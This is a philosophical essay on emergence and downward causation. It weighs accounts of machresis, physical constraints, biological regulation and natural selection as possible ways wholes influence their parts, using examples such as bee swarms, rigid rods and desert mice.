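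It is not obvious whether a latent power belongs to the whole or to the parts. Each part has the power on its own, which suggests that it belongs to the parts, but no part can use it outside the right kind of whole. The answer depends partly on how we count powers, which Carruth (2018) examines in detail in *Emergence, Reduction and the Identity and Individuation of Powers*. Some philosophers think that each power has only one kind of effect, while others think that one power can have many, as when a ball's roundness lets it roll, dent clay and reflect light in a certain pattern. They also disagree about whether a power acts alone when triggered or always acts jointly with other powers, as the powers of salt and water do when salt dissolves.

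If one power can have many effects and always acts with partners, a molecule's unusual behaviour in a brain might come from the same power it has in a test tube, combined with different partners. If each power has only one kind of effect, the unusual behaviour requires an additional power, which we have to assign to the molecule or to the brain. No observation could decide between these descriptions, because they all imply that the molecule does the same things at the same times. But we can test whether the laws that describe molecules elsewhere also predict what they do in brains. If those laws fail there, being part of a brain changes what would otherwise have happened, which is extra influence in the strong sense however we assign the power.

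### Wholes that determine the powers of their parts

The philosopher Carl Gillett assigns a larger role to the whole. In *The Scientific Emergentist and her Striking Metaphysical Mutualism* (The Brains Blog, 2016), he defends the slogan "Parts behave differently in wholes", which he draws from scientists such as the physicist Robert Laughlin. Gillett thinks that a part sometimes has powers in a whole that it would not have if the laws of simpler systems were the only laws. In his view, the whole determines that the part has these powers, a relation he calls "machresis".

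Gillett denies that machresis is a kind of causation, because it holds at a single moment between things that are in some sense the same and transfers no energy. It is not composition either, since a population of neurons does not fill the role of one of its neurons. But in *Reduction, Emergence, and the Metaphysics in Science*, Gillett (2025) adds that machresis leads to a "thin" kind of downward causation over time, in which changing the whole now would change the parts later. In an example he takes from the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, a sensory stimulus brings the neurons in an area of cortex into a common pattern of activity, which Freeman says constrains the neurons that produce it.

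Gillett can accept determination within an instant and still avoid the circle that Kim described, if the whole does not depend on the power it confers.

It is harder to see why we should credit the whole with the part's new behaviour. Gillett acknowledges a rival kind of model, in which other things at the part's own level cause it to behave differently. A neuron in an active population receives signals from other neurons, and these signals may be enough to explain why it fires when an isolated neuron would not. Laughlin's remarks do not settle the matter in Gillett's favour. In the passage Gillett quotes, Laughlin says that microscopic laws certainly govern simple organised systems, but that some of what these systems do is insensitive to the details of those laws. This insensitivity is good evidence that many different lower-level states would have led to the same result, but it is not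 evidence that the parts have started to obey new laws.

Machresis also conflicts with closure. Gillett's earlier paper, *Strong Emergence as a Defense of Non-Reductive Physicalism*, distinguishes physicalism from the completeness of physics and describes completeness as a very serious obstacle to such higher-level properties doing anything. His position therefore allows everything to be composed of physical things, but it does not allow ordinary physical laws to account for everything those things do.

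### Downward causation without new powers

In *From Multilevel Explanation to Downward Causation*, Yates (2024) tries to keep both closure and downward causation. He accepts a demanding form of closure, on which basic physical properties such as charge and distance give a cause all the powers it needs to produce its effect. But he thinks a property can also play causal roles other than giving something a power.

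Yates's example is a pair of electric charges near a point *X*. Each charge produces an electric field at *X*, and the total field depends on the directions of the two fields as well as their strengths. Suppose both charges are positive and each produces a field of strength 1. If the fields are at right angles, the total is √2, or about 1.41. If we move one charge towards the other along a circle around *X*, its distance from *X* stays the same, and so does the strength of its field there. But the total rises to √3, or about 1.73, when the angle between the fields falls to 60 degrees.

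Only the distance between the charges has changed. Yates argues that this matters only because it changes the angle. He counts the angle as a higher-level property because many combinations of distances can produce it. In his view, the angle is a condition on how the charges' powers manifest and gives them no new power. Similarly, a knife's power to cut butter manifests only if the knife touches the butter in the right way.

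It is doubtful that the angle does anything that the distances do not. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the distances of the charges from *X*, and *d* is the distance between them, then the strength of the total field, *E*, is given by

*E*² = *E*₁² + *E*₂² + *E*₁*E*₂(*r*₁² + *r*₂² − *d*²)/(*r*₁*r*₂).

No angle appears in this formula. Yates could reply that the formula holds only because of the geometry of space, and that this geometry explains the result. He considers a similar objection himself, that geometry explains why the charges have the effect they do but does not help produce it. He admits he cannot refute this objection, but finds it odd that we would need geometry to predict a particle's motion and not to explain it.

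Even if Yates is right, the angle is part of how the charges are arranged, and so part of their complete state. His argument is a good one against people who think the parts would do the same things however we arranged them, but it doesn't give the whole any influence beyond that of the parts in their arrangement.

### One choice under each account

We can compare what these accounts imply about a single choice. Suppose the oak has more scouts than the maple but no quorum yet. Suppose also that the complete state of the bees and their surroundings, together with the laws that hold everywhere else, gives the oak an 80% chance of being chosen. If the swarm had a new power that favoured the leading site, that chance might be 95%. These numbers are invented, and none of these philosophers claims that real swarms have such a power.

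| Account | How the swarm comes to choose the oak | Chance of the oak |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson's weak emergence | The oak's lead and the exact state of the bees share the power to bring about the choice | 80% |
| Yates | The bees have all the powers, and their arrangement affects how these manifest | 80% |
| Wilson's strong emergence | The swarm has a power that the state of its bees lacks | 95% |
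| Shoemaker | The smallest parts of the bees have latent powers that show only in a swarm | 95% |
| Gillett | The swarm determines that its bees have additional powers | 95% |

If biologists could put many swarms into the same complete state, they could count how often the oak won and so learn whether its chance was 80% or 95%. In practice they can't prepare even two swarms so exactly, which is one reason to look for new forces in simpler systems. A clear result of 95% would show that closure was false, but we still wouldn't know which of the last three accounts was true, or whether the new power belonged to the swarm or to its parts.

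## Whether a constraint is a cause in addition to the parts

A whole that moved its parts with a new force would violate closure. Many people who believe that wholes influence their parts have therefore looked for an influence that needs no new force, and the usual candidate is constraint. A riverbank stops water from spreading over the fields without propelling it. Perhaps a cell, a brain or a swarm likewise influences its parts by ruling out most of what they could otherwise do.

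### Influence by limitation

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave a well-known version of this idea in 1968. According to El-Hani and Queiroz's *Downward Determination* (2005), Polanyi thought that two principles control a living system. The lower is its physical and chemical processes, and the higher is its design, which harnesses those processes by setting their boundary conditions. Polanyi compared this with Galileo's experiments on balls rolling down a slope, in which Galileo chose the angle and the laws of mechanics would apply at any angle. He concluded that the structure of living things is likewise not determined by the laws of physics and chemistry.

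Polanyi is right that the laws do not fix the angle of the slope. They do not fix where the ball starts either, yet the starting point is still one of the physical facts. So is the angle, which depends on how the pieces of wood are arranged. Boundary conditions can therefore be part of the complete state of the parts even though the laws do not fix them.

The physicist Howard Pattee was interested in constraints that a system produces for itself, unlike Galileo's slope, which was set up from outside. *Physical Conditions for Primitive Functional Hierarchies* defines hierarchical control as constraints that arise within a collection of elements and affect individual elements of it. For instance, neighbouring cells in a developing organism together control the growth of a single cell. Pattee did not assume that such control reduces to physics. He thought we would have to find the physical conditions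 that make the control possible before we could understand what reduction could mean here.

The philosopher Alicia Juarrero applies the idea to Bénard cells, which form in a layer of liquid heated from below. Once the bottom is hot enough, the random motion of the molecules gives way to a pattern of rolling hexagonal cells. Each cell contains billions of molecules and turns in the opposite direction to its neighbours. Juarrero writes that a molecule caught up in a cell is "contextually constrained by the global structure which it constitutes" (quoted in Mossio, Bich and Moreno, 2013, *Emergence, Closure and Inter-level Causation in Biological Systems*).

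The anthropologist Terrence Deacon thinks that analysing a system into its parts can miss its constraints. In a passage from his book *Incomplete Nature*, quoted in *Mental Causation and Metaphysical Gloss*, he accepts that such an analysis covers all of the system's matter and energy "without residue", but says it may still miss the critical feature if a phenomenon gets its causal power from constraints. Whether he is right depends on whether a constraint is a fact beyond those about the parts, or only a fact about the parts that a careless analysis leaves out.

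### Two particles and a rod

A very simple constraint lets us see what is at stake. To say where two free particles are, we need three coordinates for each, so together they have six degrees of freedom. (We are counting only positions here.) If a light, rigid rod of length *L* joins them, their coordinates must satisfy

(*x*₁ − *x*₂)² + (*y*₁ − *y*₂)² + (*z*₁ − *z*₂)² = *L*².

This equation removes one degree of freedom and leaves five: three for the position of the rod's midpoint and two for the rod's direction.

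Suppose the two particles each have a mass of 1 kg and are at rest in empty space, 1 metre apart. A sharp blow gives one of them a speed of 2 metres per second at right angles to the line between them. If nothing joins the particles, the struck one keeps moving in a straight line at that speed and the other stays where it is. If the rod joins them, their midpoint moves at 1 metre per second while the pair spins around it at 2 radians per second. After half a turn, about 1.6 seconds later, the struck particle is momentarily at rest and the other is moving at 2 metres per second.

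In both cases, the two particles have the same masses, positions and velocities just after the blow. We cannot predict what they will do next from these facts alone, but we can if we also know the constraint. The constraint therefore seems to determine something that the parts alone do not.

But we have left out some of the parts. The rod consists of atoms, and the forces between them pull each particle inwards with 2 newtons. If we include these atoms and forces, we can derive the motion without a separate equation for the rod. The result is even slightly more accurate, because no real rod is perfectly rigid. A steel rod with a cross-section of one square millimetre would stretch by about a hundredth of a millimetre. The particles still have a sixth degree of freedom, but the rod is so stiff that we can usually ignore it.

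In this example, then, citing the constraint brings in lower-level facts that the motion already depended on. If the constraint were a further determinant, we could in principle remove it, leave every atom and force as it was, and get a different motion. We can't, because removing the constraint means cutting the rod or taking it away.

The constraint still makes a difference, and the equation includes the property that matters, the rod's length. The steel rod contains about 8 × 10²² atoms. If we replaced it with an aluminium rod of the same length, every atom would be different but the motion would hardly change. Wilson's suggestion that a weakly emergent whole has fewer degrees of freedom than its parts fits this case well, because it does not require the whole to have any new power.

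If the rod pulled with 3 newtons when the forces that atoms exert everywhere else implied 2, it would have extra influence in the strong sense. But the idea of a constraint gives us no reason to expect such a discrepancy.

### Constraints that maintain one another

Unlike the rod, organisms build and repair their own constraints. Mossio and colleagues base a theory of what is special about living things on this ability.

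They say that a thing constrains a process over a certain period if it affects the process and the process doesn't change the thing's relevant features. Blood vessels, for example, constrain the flow of oxygen because they channel oxygen to the neighbourhood of each cell instead of letting it diffuse, and over short periods the flow doesn't alter their layout. Mossio and colleagues add that constraints do not usually make new things possible. Oxygen could in principle reach every cell at the right rate without vessels, but this is extremely unlikely.

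A ball rolling down a slope does nothing to maintain the slope. In an organism, by contrast, each constraint eventually wears out and depends on others for its upkeep. A cell's membrane keeps the ingredients of its reactions together, and the cell's enzymes speed up the reactions that supply new material for the membrane. Mossio and colleagues call this mutual dependence closure of constraints, which is unrelated to the causal closure of physics. A system has closure of constraints if some of the conditions that maintain each constraint *C*ᵢ depend on another constraint *C*ⱼ, whose maintenance depends in turn on *C*ᵢ.

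A Bénard cell, a flame or a hurricane also helps to maintain itself, but through a single large structure rather than a network of constraints. The water cycle isn't such a network either, because clouds, rain and rivers turn into one another without constraining one another.

Mossio and colleagues argue that closure is an emergent kind of causation, and they specify what it emerges from. A wheel, for example, has causal powers that half a wheel lacks, and that its molecules would lack if they were not assembled. It also differs from its surroundings, on which it can act. But they think the properties of the whole wheel consist in the properties and relations of its molecules, so it has no powers beyond those of the molecules in that arrangement. By this standard every chemical bond is emergent, and they accept that consequence. Kim could accept this kind of emergence too, since he granted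 it to the vase.

They therefore reject what they call nested causation, in which a whole acts on its own parts. Once a molecule is rolling along with the others in a Bénard cell, its interactions with them explain how it moves. The cell is just these molecules in their arrangement, so it is redundant to mention the cell as a further constraint. The cell does act on the liquid around it by drawing in new molecules, but these are not yet parts of the cell.

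They give a similar account of organisms. They count only constraints, such as enzymes, as constituents of the organisation, and not the reactions that the constraints act on, even when those reactions take place inside the body. Someone could object that the glucose in a cell is part of the organism. If so, an organism does act on its parts, but only in the sense that some parts, such as enzymes and membranes, act on others.

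Mossio and colleagues leave open the possibility of nested causation. They say we would have a reason to accept it if the same molecule, under the same conditions, obeyed different laws when considered as part of a whole. We might also have a reason if nobody could determine a system's behaviour, even in principle, from a description of its parts and their relations. They know of no compelling case of either kind in biology.

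### Same-level causes and composition

Constraints in organisms often seem to work from the top down. In *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, Craver and Bechtel (2007) give the example of Hal, whose muscle cells begin to use more glucose when he starts a tennis match. It seems natural to say that something the whole man did changed what his cells were doing.

Craver and Bechtel agree that Hal changed it, but they separate two relations that this way of speaking combines. The first is composition, because Hal's playing tennis consists partly of nerve signals arriving at his muscles. The second is ordinary causation between things at the same level. The signals make the muscle cells break down ATP, a molecule that supplies the energy for contraction. This produces ADP, which can accept phosphate groups near the end of the chain of reactions that breaks down glucose. Earlier reactions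 in the chain can then proceed, and the cell processes more glucose. Craver and Bechtel call the result a mechanistically mediated effect.

Craver and Bechtel give several reasons for not counting composition as causation. We normally expect a cause to be distinct from its effect and to come before it, but a whole and its parts are in the same place at the same time. We also expect effects to depend on causes and not the other way round, whereas a change in the whole is always a change in some of its parts. For example, a vendor who pushes a cart of hot dogs to the corner has already moved the hot dogs, so paying him again for moving them would be paying twice for the same work. Craver and Bechtel admit that these arguments are not decisive, since someone could adopt a looser notion of causation.

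Craver and Bechtel's account of Hal's tennis match is convincing because biochemists know the steps, but it is not evidence that every case works this way. They assume from the start that lower-level mechanisms explain all higher-level causes, and they treat strong emergence as a separate topic. They provide a way to translate claims about downward causation. If the translation succeeds, as it does for Hal, the case does not support extra influence in the strong sense.

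The philosopher John Heil reaches a similar conclusion about Sperry's wheel. In *The Last Word on Emergence* (2023), he says that this is a case of "downward causal explanation, but not downward causation". To say that the molecules moved because the wheel rolled is to refer to all their interactions at once. Heil accepts that molecules in a collection behave in ways they would not behave outside it, but he attributes this to the powers of the individual molecules. This explanation leaves room for strong emergence, because the individual molecules might have latent powers of the kind Shoemaker described. To rule these out, Heil would also have to claim that the molecules have only the powers we already know from simpler systems. In *Emergence explains nothing and is bad science*, Heil complains that people who talk of emergence mistake gaps in explanation for gaps in reality.

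*Mental Causation and Metaphysical Gloss* argues that Heil and Deacon make almost the same claim. Deacon describes the influence of a system's organisation as a formal cause, Aristotle's term for the form or pattern of a thing, and does not suggest that the organisation pushes anything. His warning is correct for an analysis of the parts one by one, but not for an analysis of their complete state.

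### Making an outcome more likely

If constraints do not push, perhaps "causation" is the wrong word for what they do. The philosopher Menno Hulswit points out that constraining, selecting or organising something is not the same as bringing it about. El-Hani and Queiroz agree, and propose the term "downward determination" instead.

On their account, a general principle of organisation, *W*, determines a process *p* among the parts if *p* is more likely with *W* than it would have been without it:

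P(*p* | *W*) > P(*p* | not *W*).

The principle restricts how the parts can behave, without being an event or producing anything. The resulting coordination allows the whole to do things it otherwise couldn't. El-Hani and Queiroz mean this as a claim about the world, not only about how we explain it.

The rod easily meets their condition. Let *W* be the principle that the two particles stay a fixed distance apart, and let *p* be the process in which the second particle starts to move after a blow to the first. The probability of *p* is 1 with the rod and 0 without it. But the complete state of the parts also differs between these two cases. If *s* is the complete state of the particles and the rod, then *s* already guarantees *W*, and so

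P(*p* | *s* and *W*) = P(*p* | *s*).

Someone who knows *s* learns nothing more about *p* from *W*. The inequality therefore captures difference-making influence, and El-Hani and Queiroz do not argue for extra influence in the strong sense.

They also discuss an example from Symons that comes closer to the strong claim. A law school dean tells new students to look left and right, because one of them won't be there at the end of the year. Symons asks us to imagine that this is a law of nature. He estimates that the students' average chance of graduating would then be about 66% if they sat in a row but only 50% if they sat in a circle, so the seating plan would change what was likely to happen to each of them.

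Symons admits that the example is contrived, because the imaginary law already refers to structure. Ordinary laws also refer to structure in a way, since the force between two particles depends on the distance between them. A law that applied only to things arranged in a certain kind of whole would be one of Broad's special laws. We would need evidence that such a law existed, and calling its effect a constraint would not provide any.

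### Constraints as ordinary causes

The philosopher Lauren Ross argues in *Causal Constraints in the Life and Social Sciences* that many constraints are simply causes. Her argument relies on Woodward's intervention-based theory of causation.

Her best example is a blood clot that forms in a large leg vein. It often lodges in the lungs, because the leg veins lead there and the vessels then become too narrow for it to pass. Removing the clot would prevent the blockage, while connecting the veins differently would only move it. Both the clot and the vessels are causes, but the clot affects whether damage occurs and the vessels affect where. Similarly, a switch controls whether current flows, and the wiring controls whether it rings a bell or lights a bulb.

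Ross says that a causal constraint limits the possible outcomes of a process, is external to that process, is relatively fixed, and guides the outcome without triggering it.

This is a good reason to call the rod a cause of the particles' motion. The rod is a cause in addition to the two particles, just as the vessels are a cause in addition to the blood. But it is not a cause in addition to the particles and the rod's own atoms, and Ross does not say that it is.

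Amin, in *The Philosopher's Error*, tries to extend her account. He argues that a whole can constrain the parts that constitute it, contrary to Craver and Bechtel. His example is the structural connectome, the network of physical connections in a brain. In a 2022 study that Amin describes, Weninger and colleagues used brain scans to classify patterns of activity by how rare they were, counting rare patterns as richer in information. They then calculated the least energy needed to steer the brain from one pattern to another, both in a model of the real network and in a randomised one that kept the overall distribution of connections and their strengths. The real network needed less energy and was particularly well suited to reaching the information-rich patterns. Amin concludes that the connectome acts on the lower-level mechanisms that constitute it.

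Weninger and colleagues compared two models and did not alter the connections in actual brains, but their result is reasonable evidence that the layout of the connections affects how easily activity changes. It does not follow that a whole affects its own parts, because patterns of activity are not parts of the connectome in the way that molecules are parts of a wheel. The connections and the activity are both aspects of the complete state of the brain's parts, and the connections, which change slowly, affect the activity, which changes quickly.

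Amin's argument also fits badly with Ross's account. He says constraints resemble composition because their influence runs in both directions, but Ross says a vessel directs the blood without the blood determining the vessel's features. She also thinks a constraint is external to the process it limits, and no whole is external to its parts. Amin applies this condition by treating the connectome as external to the patterns of activity, which makes the case look like an ordinary interaction between features of a brain.

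### Constraints that depend on the state of the system

A rod excludes the same motions whatever happens to it, so it would be odd to say it selects among motions. A constraint is more like a choice if what it excludes depends on the current state of the system or its surroundings.

Pattee identified one physical condition for constraints of this kind. According to Pattee (2001), in *The Physics of Symbols*, measurement and control require constraints that are non-integrable, which means that they restrict how a system can move at each moment without restricting where it can end up. An ice skate is a standard example. We can describe its state by its position on the ice, *x* and *y*, and the angle *θ* at which it points. Since the blade cannot slide sideways, its velocity must satisfy

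*v*ₓ sin *θ* − *v*ᵧ cos *θ* = 0.

At any moment the skate can only glide along the blade or turn, but by combining these motions a skater can reach any point on the ice and face in any direction there. The rod's equation, by contrast, permanently rules out some positions. A non-integrable constraint like the skate's leaves alternatives open, but it is not enough for selection, because something else, here the skater, has to choose among them.

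Biologists call the further ingredient regulation. Bich, Mossio and colleagues (2015), in *Biological regulation*, distinguish it from the stability of a network that settles down again after a disturbance. They say regulation requires a dedicated subsystem that can operate with some independence from the processes it controls. One of their examples is the lac operon, a group of bacterial genes for digesting the sugar lactose. Without lactose, a repressor protein binds to the DNA and largely blocks these genes. When lactose enters the cell, a molecule made from it binds to the repressor and changes its shape, so it comes off the DNA and the cell starts to make the enzymes that digest lactose.

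A honeybee swarm is subject to both kinds of constraint. The walls of a tree cavity limit how many bees fit inside, whatever the bees are doing. The scouts' signals depend on what the scouts have found and how many have gathered at a site, and these signals determine when the resting bees warm up and leave. The scouts come close to being a dedicated subsystem of the kind Bich and colleagues describe.

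Regulation makes difference-making influence more flexible, but it does not add any influence beyond that of the parts. The complete state of a bacterium and its surroundings includes the lactose, the repressor and the shape the repressor takes when the two interact. Ordinary chemistry explains each step, but not why the bacterium contains a protein that responds so usefully to lactose. Deacon allows that an analysis into parts can track constraints if it already assumes the history that produced them, and the repressor's history goes back far beyond the life of any one cell.

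## Past selection as the reason why the parts are as they are

Donald Campbell's case for downward causation is about why organisms contain such useful parts as the lactose repressor, and it requires no new force.

### Campbell's termites

Campbell asks why worker termites and ants have such good jaws. The hinge and the muscle attachments are close to what an engineer who understood levers would choose. *Downward Causation*, a lecture on the Counterbalance website, retells the argument. A biochemist can say that the insect's DNA specifies certain proteins, which form the jaw. This is true but doesn't explain why termites have that DNA and not some other. The lecturer estimates that about 10²⁰⁰ different proteins are chemically possible. There are already that many possible chains of 154 amino acids using the 20 standard kinds, and only a minute fraction of them can have existed.

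Campbell's answer is natural selection, which works in a loop that takes at least one generation:

1. Because of mutation, termite colonies differ in a gene for a jaw protein.
2. The protein forms part of each worker's jaw, and how well the whole jaw cuts wood affects how much food the colony gets.
3. Colonies with better jaws leave more daughter colonies. (Workers hardly ever breed, so the colony's king and queen pass the gene on.)
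4. In the next generation, more colonies carry the gene, so more termites contain the protein, and the loop begins again.

Suppose 1% of colonies carry the gene and leave 10% more daughter colonies than the others. If *p* is the share of colonies with the gene, the ratio *p*/(1 − *p*) grows by a factor of 1.1 in every generation. The gene reaches half of the colonies after about 48 generations and 99% of them after about 96. Many more termites then contain the protein, although ordinary chemistry describes each molecule of it throughout.

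In a sentence quoted by the philosopher Agustín Vicente in *Where to look for emergent properties*, Campbell introduced downward causation by saying that when selection works through life and death at a higher level, the laws of that level "determine in part the distribution of lower-level events and substances". The word "distribution" is important because Campbell is explaining where certain proteins occur and how common they are, not how any of them behaves. He also made a stronger statement, reproduced on the Principia Cybernetica Web, that lower-level processes "act in conformity to the laws of the higher level". The termite example supports only the weaker statement. The stronger one could suggest that molecules in a jaw obey the law of the lever instead of the laws of chemistry.

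Campbell adds the case of soldier termites, whose jaws are so specialised for fighting that the soldiers depend on workers for food. We have to mention the colony's division of labour to explain why those jaws exist, and so why their proteins do. The relevant whole can therefore be larger than a single organism.

### Selection as the removal of variants

The cosmologist George Ellis has developed Campbell's idea in several papers. Ellis, in *Top-down causation and emergence*, lists adaptive selection as one of five kinds of top-down causation. Many entities vary, their surroundings favour some of them, and the rest disappear. Ellis (2020), in *Emergence in Solid State Physics and Biology*, expresses this as an operation on a set. In a simplified version of his notation,

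S(*v*): *G* → *G*′,

where *G* is the set of gene variants in a population before selection, *v* is the characteristic of the whole organism that helps it survive, and *G*′ is the set of variants that remain. Ellis describes this as downward causation that deletes lower-level elements. It also changes what happens at the level of the genes, because cells can only make proteins from the genes they have inherited.

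One of Ellis's examples is the Arctic cod, which lives near the North Pole in water that is often below 0 °C. Antifreeze proteins in its body fluids keep ice crystals from tearing its cells apart. He concludes that the cold sea helped determine details of the fish's DNA. Similarly, polar bears have genes for white fur and black bears have genes for black fur because their ancestors lived in different places. His test for top-down causation is whether changing the surroundings produces a population with different genes.

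This is a reasonable test of whether the surroundings make a difference. But Ellis also calls natural selection strongly emergent, using the term in a different sense from Wilson. He means that nobody could deduce the results of selection from physics, even in principle, because mutation is random and because physics has no concept of survival. Neither reason shows that an organism or its surroundings has a power that the complete state of the parts lacks. A physicist with no concept of survival might still be able to calculate where the molecules of a cod would go.

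### Why Vicente and Bird look to selection rather than complexity

Many emergentists look for new causal powers in complicated systems that maintain themselves. Vicente thinks this leads to a stalemate in which neither emergentists nor reductionists have an argument that should persuade the other side. For example, air drawn into a hurricane swirls as it would not have done elsewhere. Emergentists attribute the swirling to the hurricane itself, while reductionists say that the interactions of the air molecules would fully explain it if anyone could work them out.

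Selection seems more promising to Vicente because it depends on what a thing does. A clockmaker picks a cogwheel because it transmits a certain movement, and a wheel of another metal would do if it transmitted that movement equally well. Similarly, hearts are common because they pump blood. The philosopher Alexander Bird makes a similar argument in *Causal Exclusion and Evolved Emergent Properties*, that functional properties with an evolutionary history can escape Kim's exclusion argument.

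There is good evidence that selection can favour the same effect when different genes produce it. Haug (2007), in *Of Mice and Metaphysics*, describes research on rock pocket mice in the deserts of the American Southwest. Most of these mice have light fur and live on light rock, but on several dark lava flows, hundreds of kilometres apart, nearly all of them have dark fur. Owls are among their main predators, and experiments have shown that owls catch light and dark mice at different rates. At Pinacate in Arizona, Nachman, Hoekstra and D'Agostino caught 17 dark mice and found a dark variant of a pigment gene, with four mutations that always occurred together. All 17 had at least one copy of this variant, and eleven had two. Hoekstra and Nachman found none of these mutations in dark mice on three lava flows in New Mexico, where dark fur had apparently evolved through other genes.

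Two standard statistical tests did not detect selection on the pigment gene at Pinacate. However, fur colour there did not follow ancestry traced through mitochondrial DNA, so the dark mice are unlikely to be simply a separate lineage. A later study used a simple model of migration and selection to estimate that light fur reduces fitness on dark rock by 1.3% to 39%. The range is wide, but the case that camouflage explains the fur colour is strong.

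Vicente's main example is a lion that kills the weakest antelope in a herd. The antelope died because the lion's tooth opened its jugular vein, but it also died because it was the weakest. It would probably still have died if the bite had landed elsewhere or the chase had been longer, but it would have had a much better chance if it had not been the weakest. Adding a weaker antelope to the herd could even have saved it without anyone touching it. Vicente infers that being the weakest is a cause of the death, and that no explanation that leaves out this relation can convey the same information.

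Vicente also imagines that God knows every physical detail of this antelope's death. God might still wrongly predict that the lion will kill any antelope with the same build and speed, even one that belongs to a feebler herd. But God would make this mistake only if he did not know the state of the other herd. Someone who knew the complete state of the lion and of every antelope could work out the result without using the word "weakest". Vicente would reply that we still could not learn from a long list of herds and deaths what the cases have in common. He would be right, and this is a good reason to count the relation as a difference-maker, but it gives us no reason to think that the relation changes what the complete state of the herd would have produced.

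Vicente accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause, and says only that sufficient causes are not the only ones. He sets aside Kim's exclusion principle because we feel no tension between the two explanations of the antelope's death. This is weak support, since we may feel no tension just because we have not thought about the matter hard enough. His appeal to Woodward's theory of causation is stronger, although he admits that the theory gives a less clear answer for hearts, because nobody can stop a heart from being a pump while leaving its physical properties as they were.

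### Triggering and structuring causes

The philosopher Fred Dretske offers a simpler account of how a historical explanation and a physical one can both be correct. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he distinguishes a triggering cause, which makes something happen now, from a structuring cause, which sets up the system so that the trigger has that effect. When a room cools and a thermostat turns on the furnace, the fall in temperature is the triggering cause. The electrician who connected the thermostat to the furnace is a structuring cause. If the electrician had connected it to a doorbell instead, the same fall in temperature would have rung the bell.

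Lactose triggers the release of the repressor from a bacterium's DNA, and past selection is a structuring cause of the arrangement that makes this release useful. The arrival of a fifteenth scout at the oak triggers the signals that warm up the swarm. If Seeley and colleagues are right, selection among earlier swarms is a structuring cause of the scouts' response to that arrival.

A structuring cause affects an event only through the structure it leaves behind. Let *s* be the complete present state of a system and its surroundings, *H* the history that produced that state, and *e* what happens next. Then

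P(*e* | *s* and *H*) = P(*e* | *s*).

If the same wires had come together by accident, they would turn on the furnace just as reliably. A termite that matched another molecule for molecule but had no ancestors would chew wood just as well. This is why Kim's argument does not threaten structuring causes. He asks whether anything besides the present base can contribute to the effect, and past selection contributes by helping to produce that base.

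### Effects on later parts

A termite's jaws affect which proteins later termites contain, but not which proteins the jaws themselves contain, so it is not obvious that this is downward causation. *How causal is "circular causality"?* distinguishes ordinary causation by large objects from reflexive downward causation, in which a whole acts on the constituents that realize it. Jaws that help a colony leave descendants seem more like Kim's falling vase, which acts only on things outside itself. Campbell conceded as much when he said the causation runs downward only if we treat several generations as a single instant.

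If the whole is instead the population, which persists while its members come and go, its present variety affects its later composition. Umerez quotes the philosopher Samir Okasha, who asks whether downward causation occurs in such cases, where selection at a higher level affects things at a lower level. We can say yes if the earlier state of a whole counts as acting downward on its later members. But Kim does not object to that, since he accepts that a flying bird's motion now helps to determine where its tail will be a moment later.

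Learning by trial and error comes closer to what Campbell's critics ask for, because it happens within one individual. Ellis cites Gerald Edelman's theory that learning works by selection among groups of neurons, on a timescale of minutes. If an animal's successful actions strengthen some of its neural connections, the behaviour of the whole animal changes parts that the animal keeps. But the connections change only after the actions, so the whole does not act on its parts at the same instant.

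### The separate causes of each birth and death

A mouse's birth has physical causes, and so does its death when an owl catches it. Haug generalizes this into a principle he calls the completeness of Darwinian biology, under which births, deaths, mutations, genetic recombination and similar events completely determine every evolutionary outcome. If these events already account for the darkening of a population, a separate force of selection would have no further effect. Haug accepts this conclusion, which seems to follow from his principle.

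Camouflage can be relevant even when we have a complete account of each death. Suppose that owls catch 100 mice on a lava flow and that 80 of them are light. From a complete account of each death, we would know how the mice died and could count the light ones. But if the owls had caught 80 other light mice, the population would have changed in almost the same way. On pale rock, they would probably have caught more of the dark ones. The change in the population therefore depends on how well fur matches rock, and hardly at all on which individual mice of each color die.

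The philosopher Timothy O'Connor raises a wider version of the objection against Ellis. If more basic physical facts fix all the higher-level facts, and we include the whole universe and its past, then everything seems to happen at the lowest physical level. Ellis replies that quantum events have influenced evolution, for instance when cosmic rays caused mutations, so the early universe did not determine which species would exist. He also finds it absurd that the early universe could already have contained the Battle of Trafalgar.

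This reply does not show that wholes add any causal influence. If mutations occur by chance, the earlier physical state leaves several outcomes open and gives each a probability. To have extra influence in the strong sense, an organism or its surroundings would have to make these probabilities differ from those the ordinary laws imply, and Ellis gives no evidence that this happens. A later paper, *Efficient, Formal, Material, and Final Causes in Biology and Technology* (Ellis, 2023), holds that causal closure exists only when we take all the levels together. The examples of selection do not support this, because cold seawater, ice crystals and owls are physical things, and a complete physical description would include them.

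### What selection explains about an individual

The philosopher Elliott Sober thinks selection explains the makeup of a population but not why its individual members have the traits they do. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), he imagines a classroom that admits only children who read at third-grade level. The admission rule explains why all the children in the room read at that level, but not why Sam, who is one of them, does. We would have to look at how Sam learned to read to explain that. Likewise, selection explains why nearly all the mice on a lava flow are dark, but a particular mouse is dark because of the genes it got from its parents.

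Karen Neander replied in 1988 that the classroom example leaves out the cumulative effects of selection. The genes of a new generation depend on which animals survived in the last one, whereas the children's reading does not depend on who was in the room before them. Suppose an effective jaw requires gene *A* and then a further mutation, *B*, which occurs in one birth in a million. If a million insects are born in each generation and ten of them carry *A*, an insect with both will appear about once in 100,000 generations. If selection has spread *A* to the entire population, about one will appear in each generation. Selection for *A* can therefore help explain why the complete jaw arose, as well as why it later became common.

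Neander is clearly right about this, but Sober can accept it as a further fact about the population. It is still unclear whether selection explains why this insect has the jaw, partly because the answer depends on whether the same insect could have had different parents. If it could not, it would probably not have existed without the earlier selection, and we cannot say that selection gave it a better jaw than it would otherwise have had. If it could, the earlier selection may explain its jaw.

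Dretske sided with Sober about inherited behaviour. He thought natural selection explains why there are animals with a certain internal wiring, while an individual's genes explain why it has that wiring. He therefore looked to learning for structuring causes in an individual's own history. His view limits how far the comparison with the electrician applies, because the electrician worked on that very thermostat, but selection did not act on this particular termite.

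But the kind of historical influence Campbell needs does not depend on who is right in this dispute. He wants to know why proteins of this kind are present and common, which is a question about populations, and Sober and Neander agree that selection helps explain this.

### Whether natural selection is a cause

All of this assumes that selection is a cause, which Denis Walsh, Tim Lewens and André Ariew deny in *The Trials of Life* (2002). They hold that the only causal processes in evolution take place in individuals or at lower levels, and that natural selection is a statistical trend that results from them. Mohan Matthen and Ariew similarly describe selection as a "running tally of lower level events". Perhaps selection does not make mice darker, just as a rise in a town's death rate does not kill anybody.

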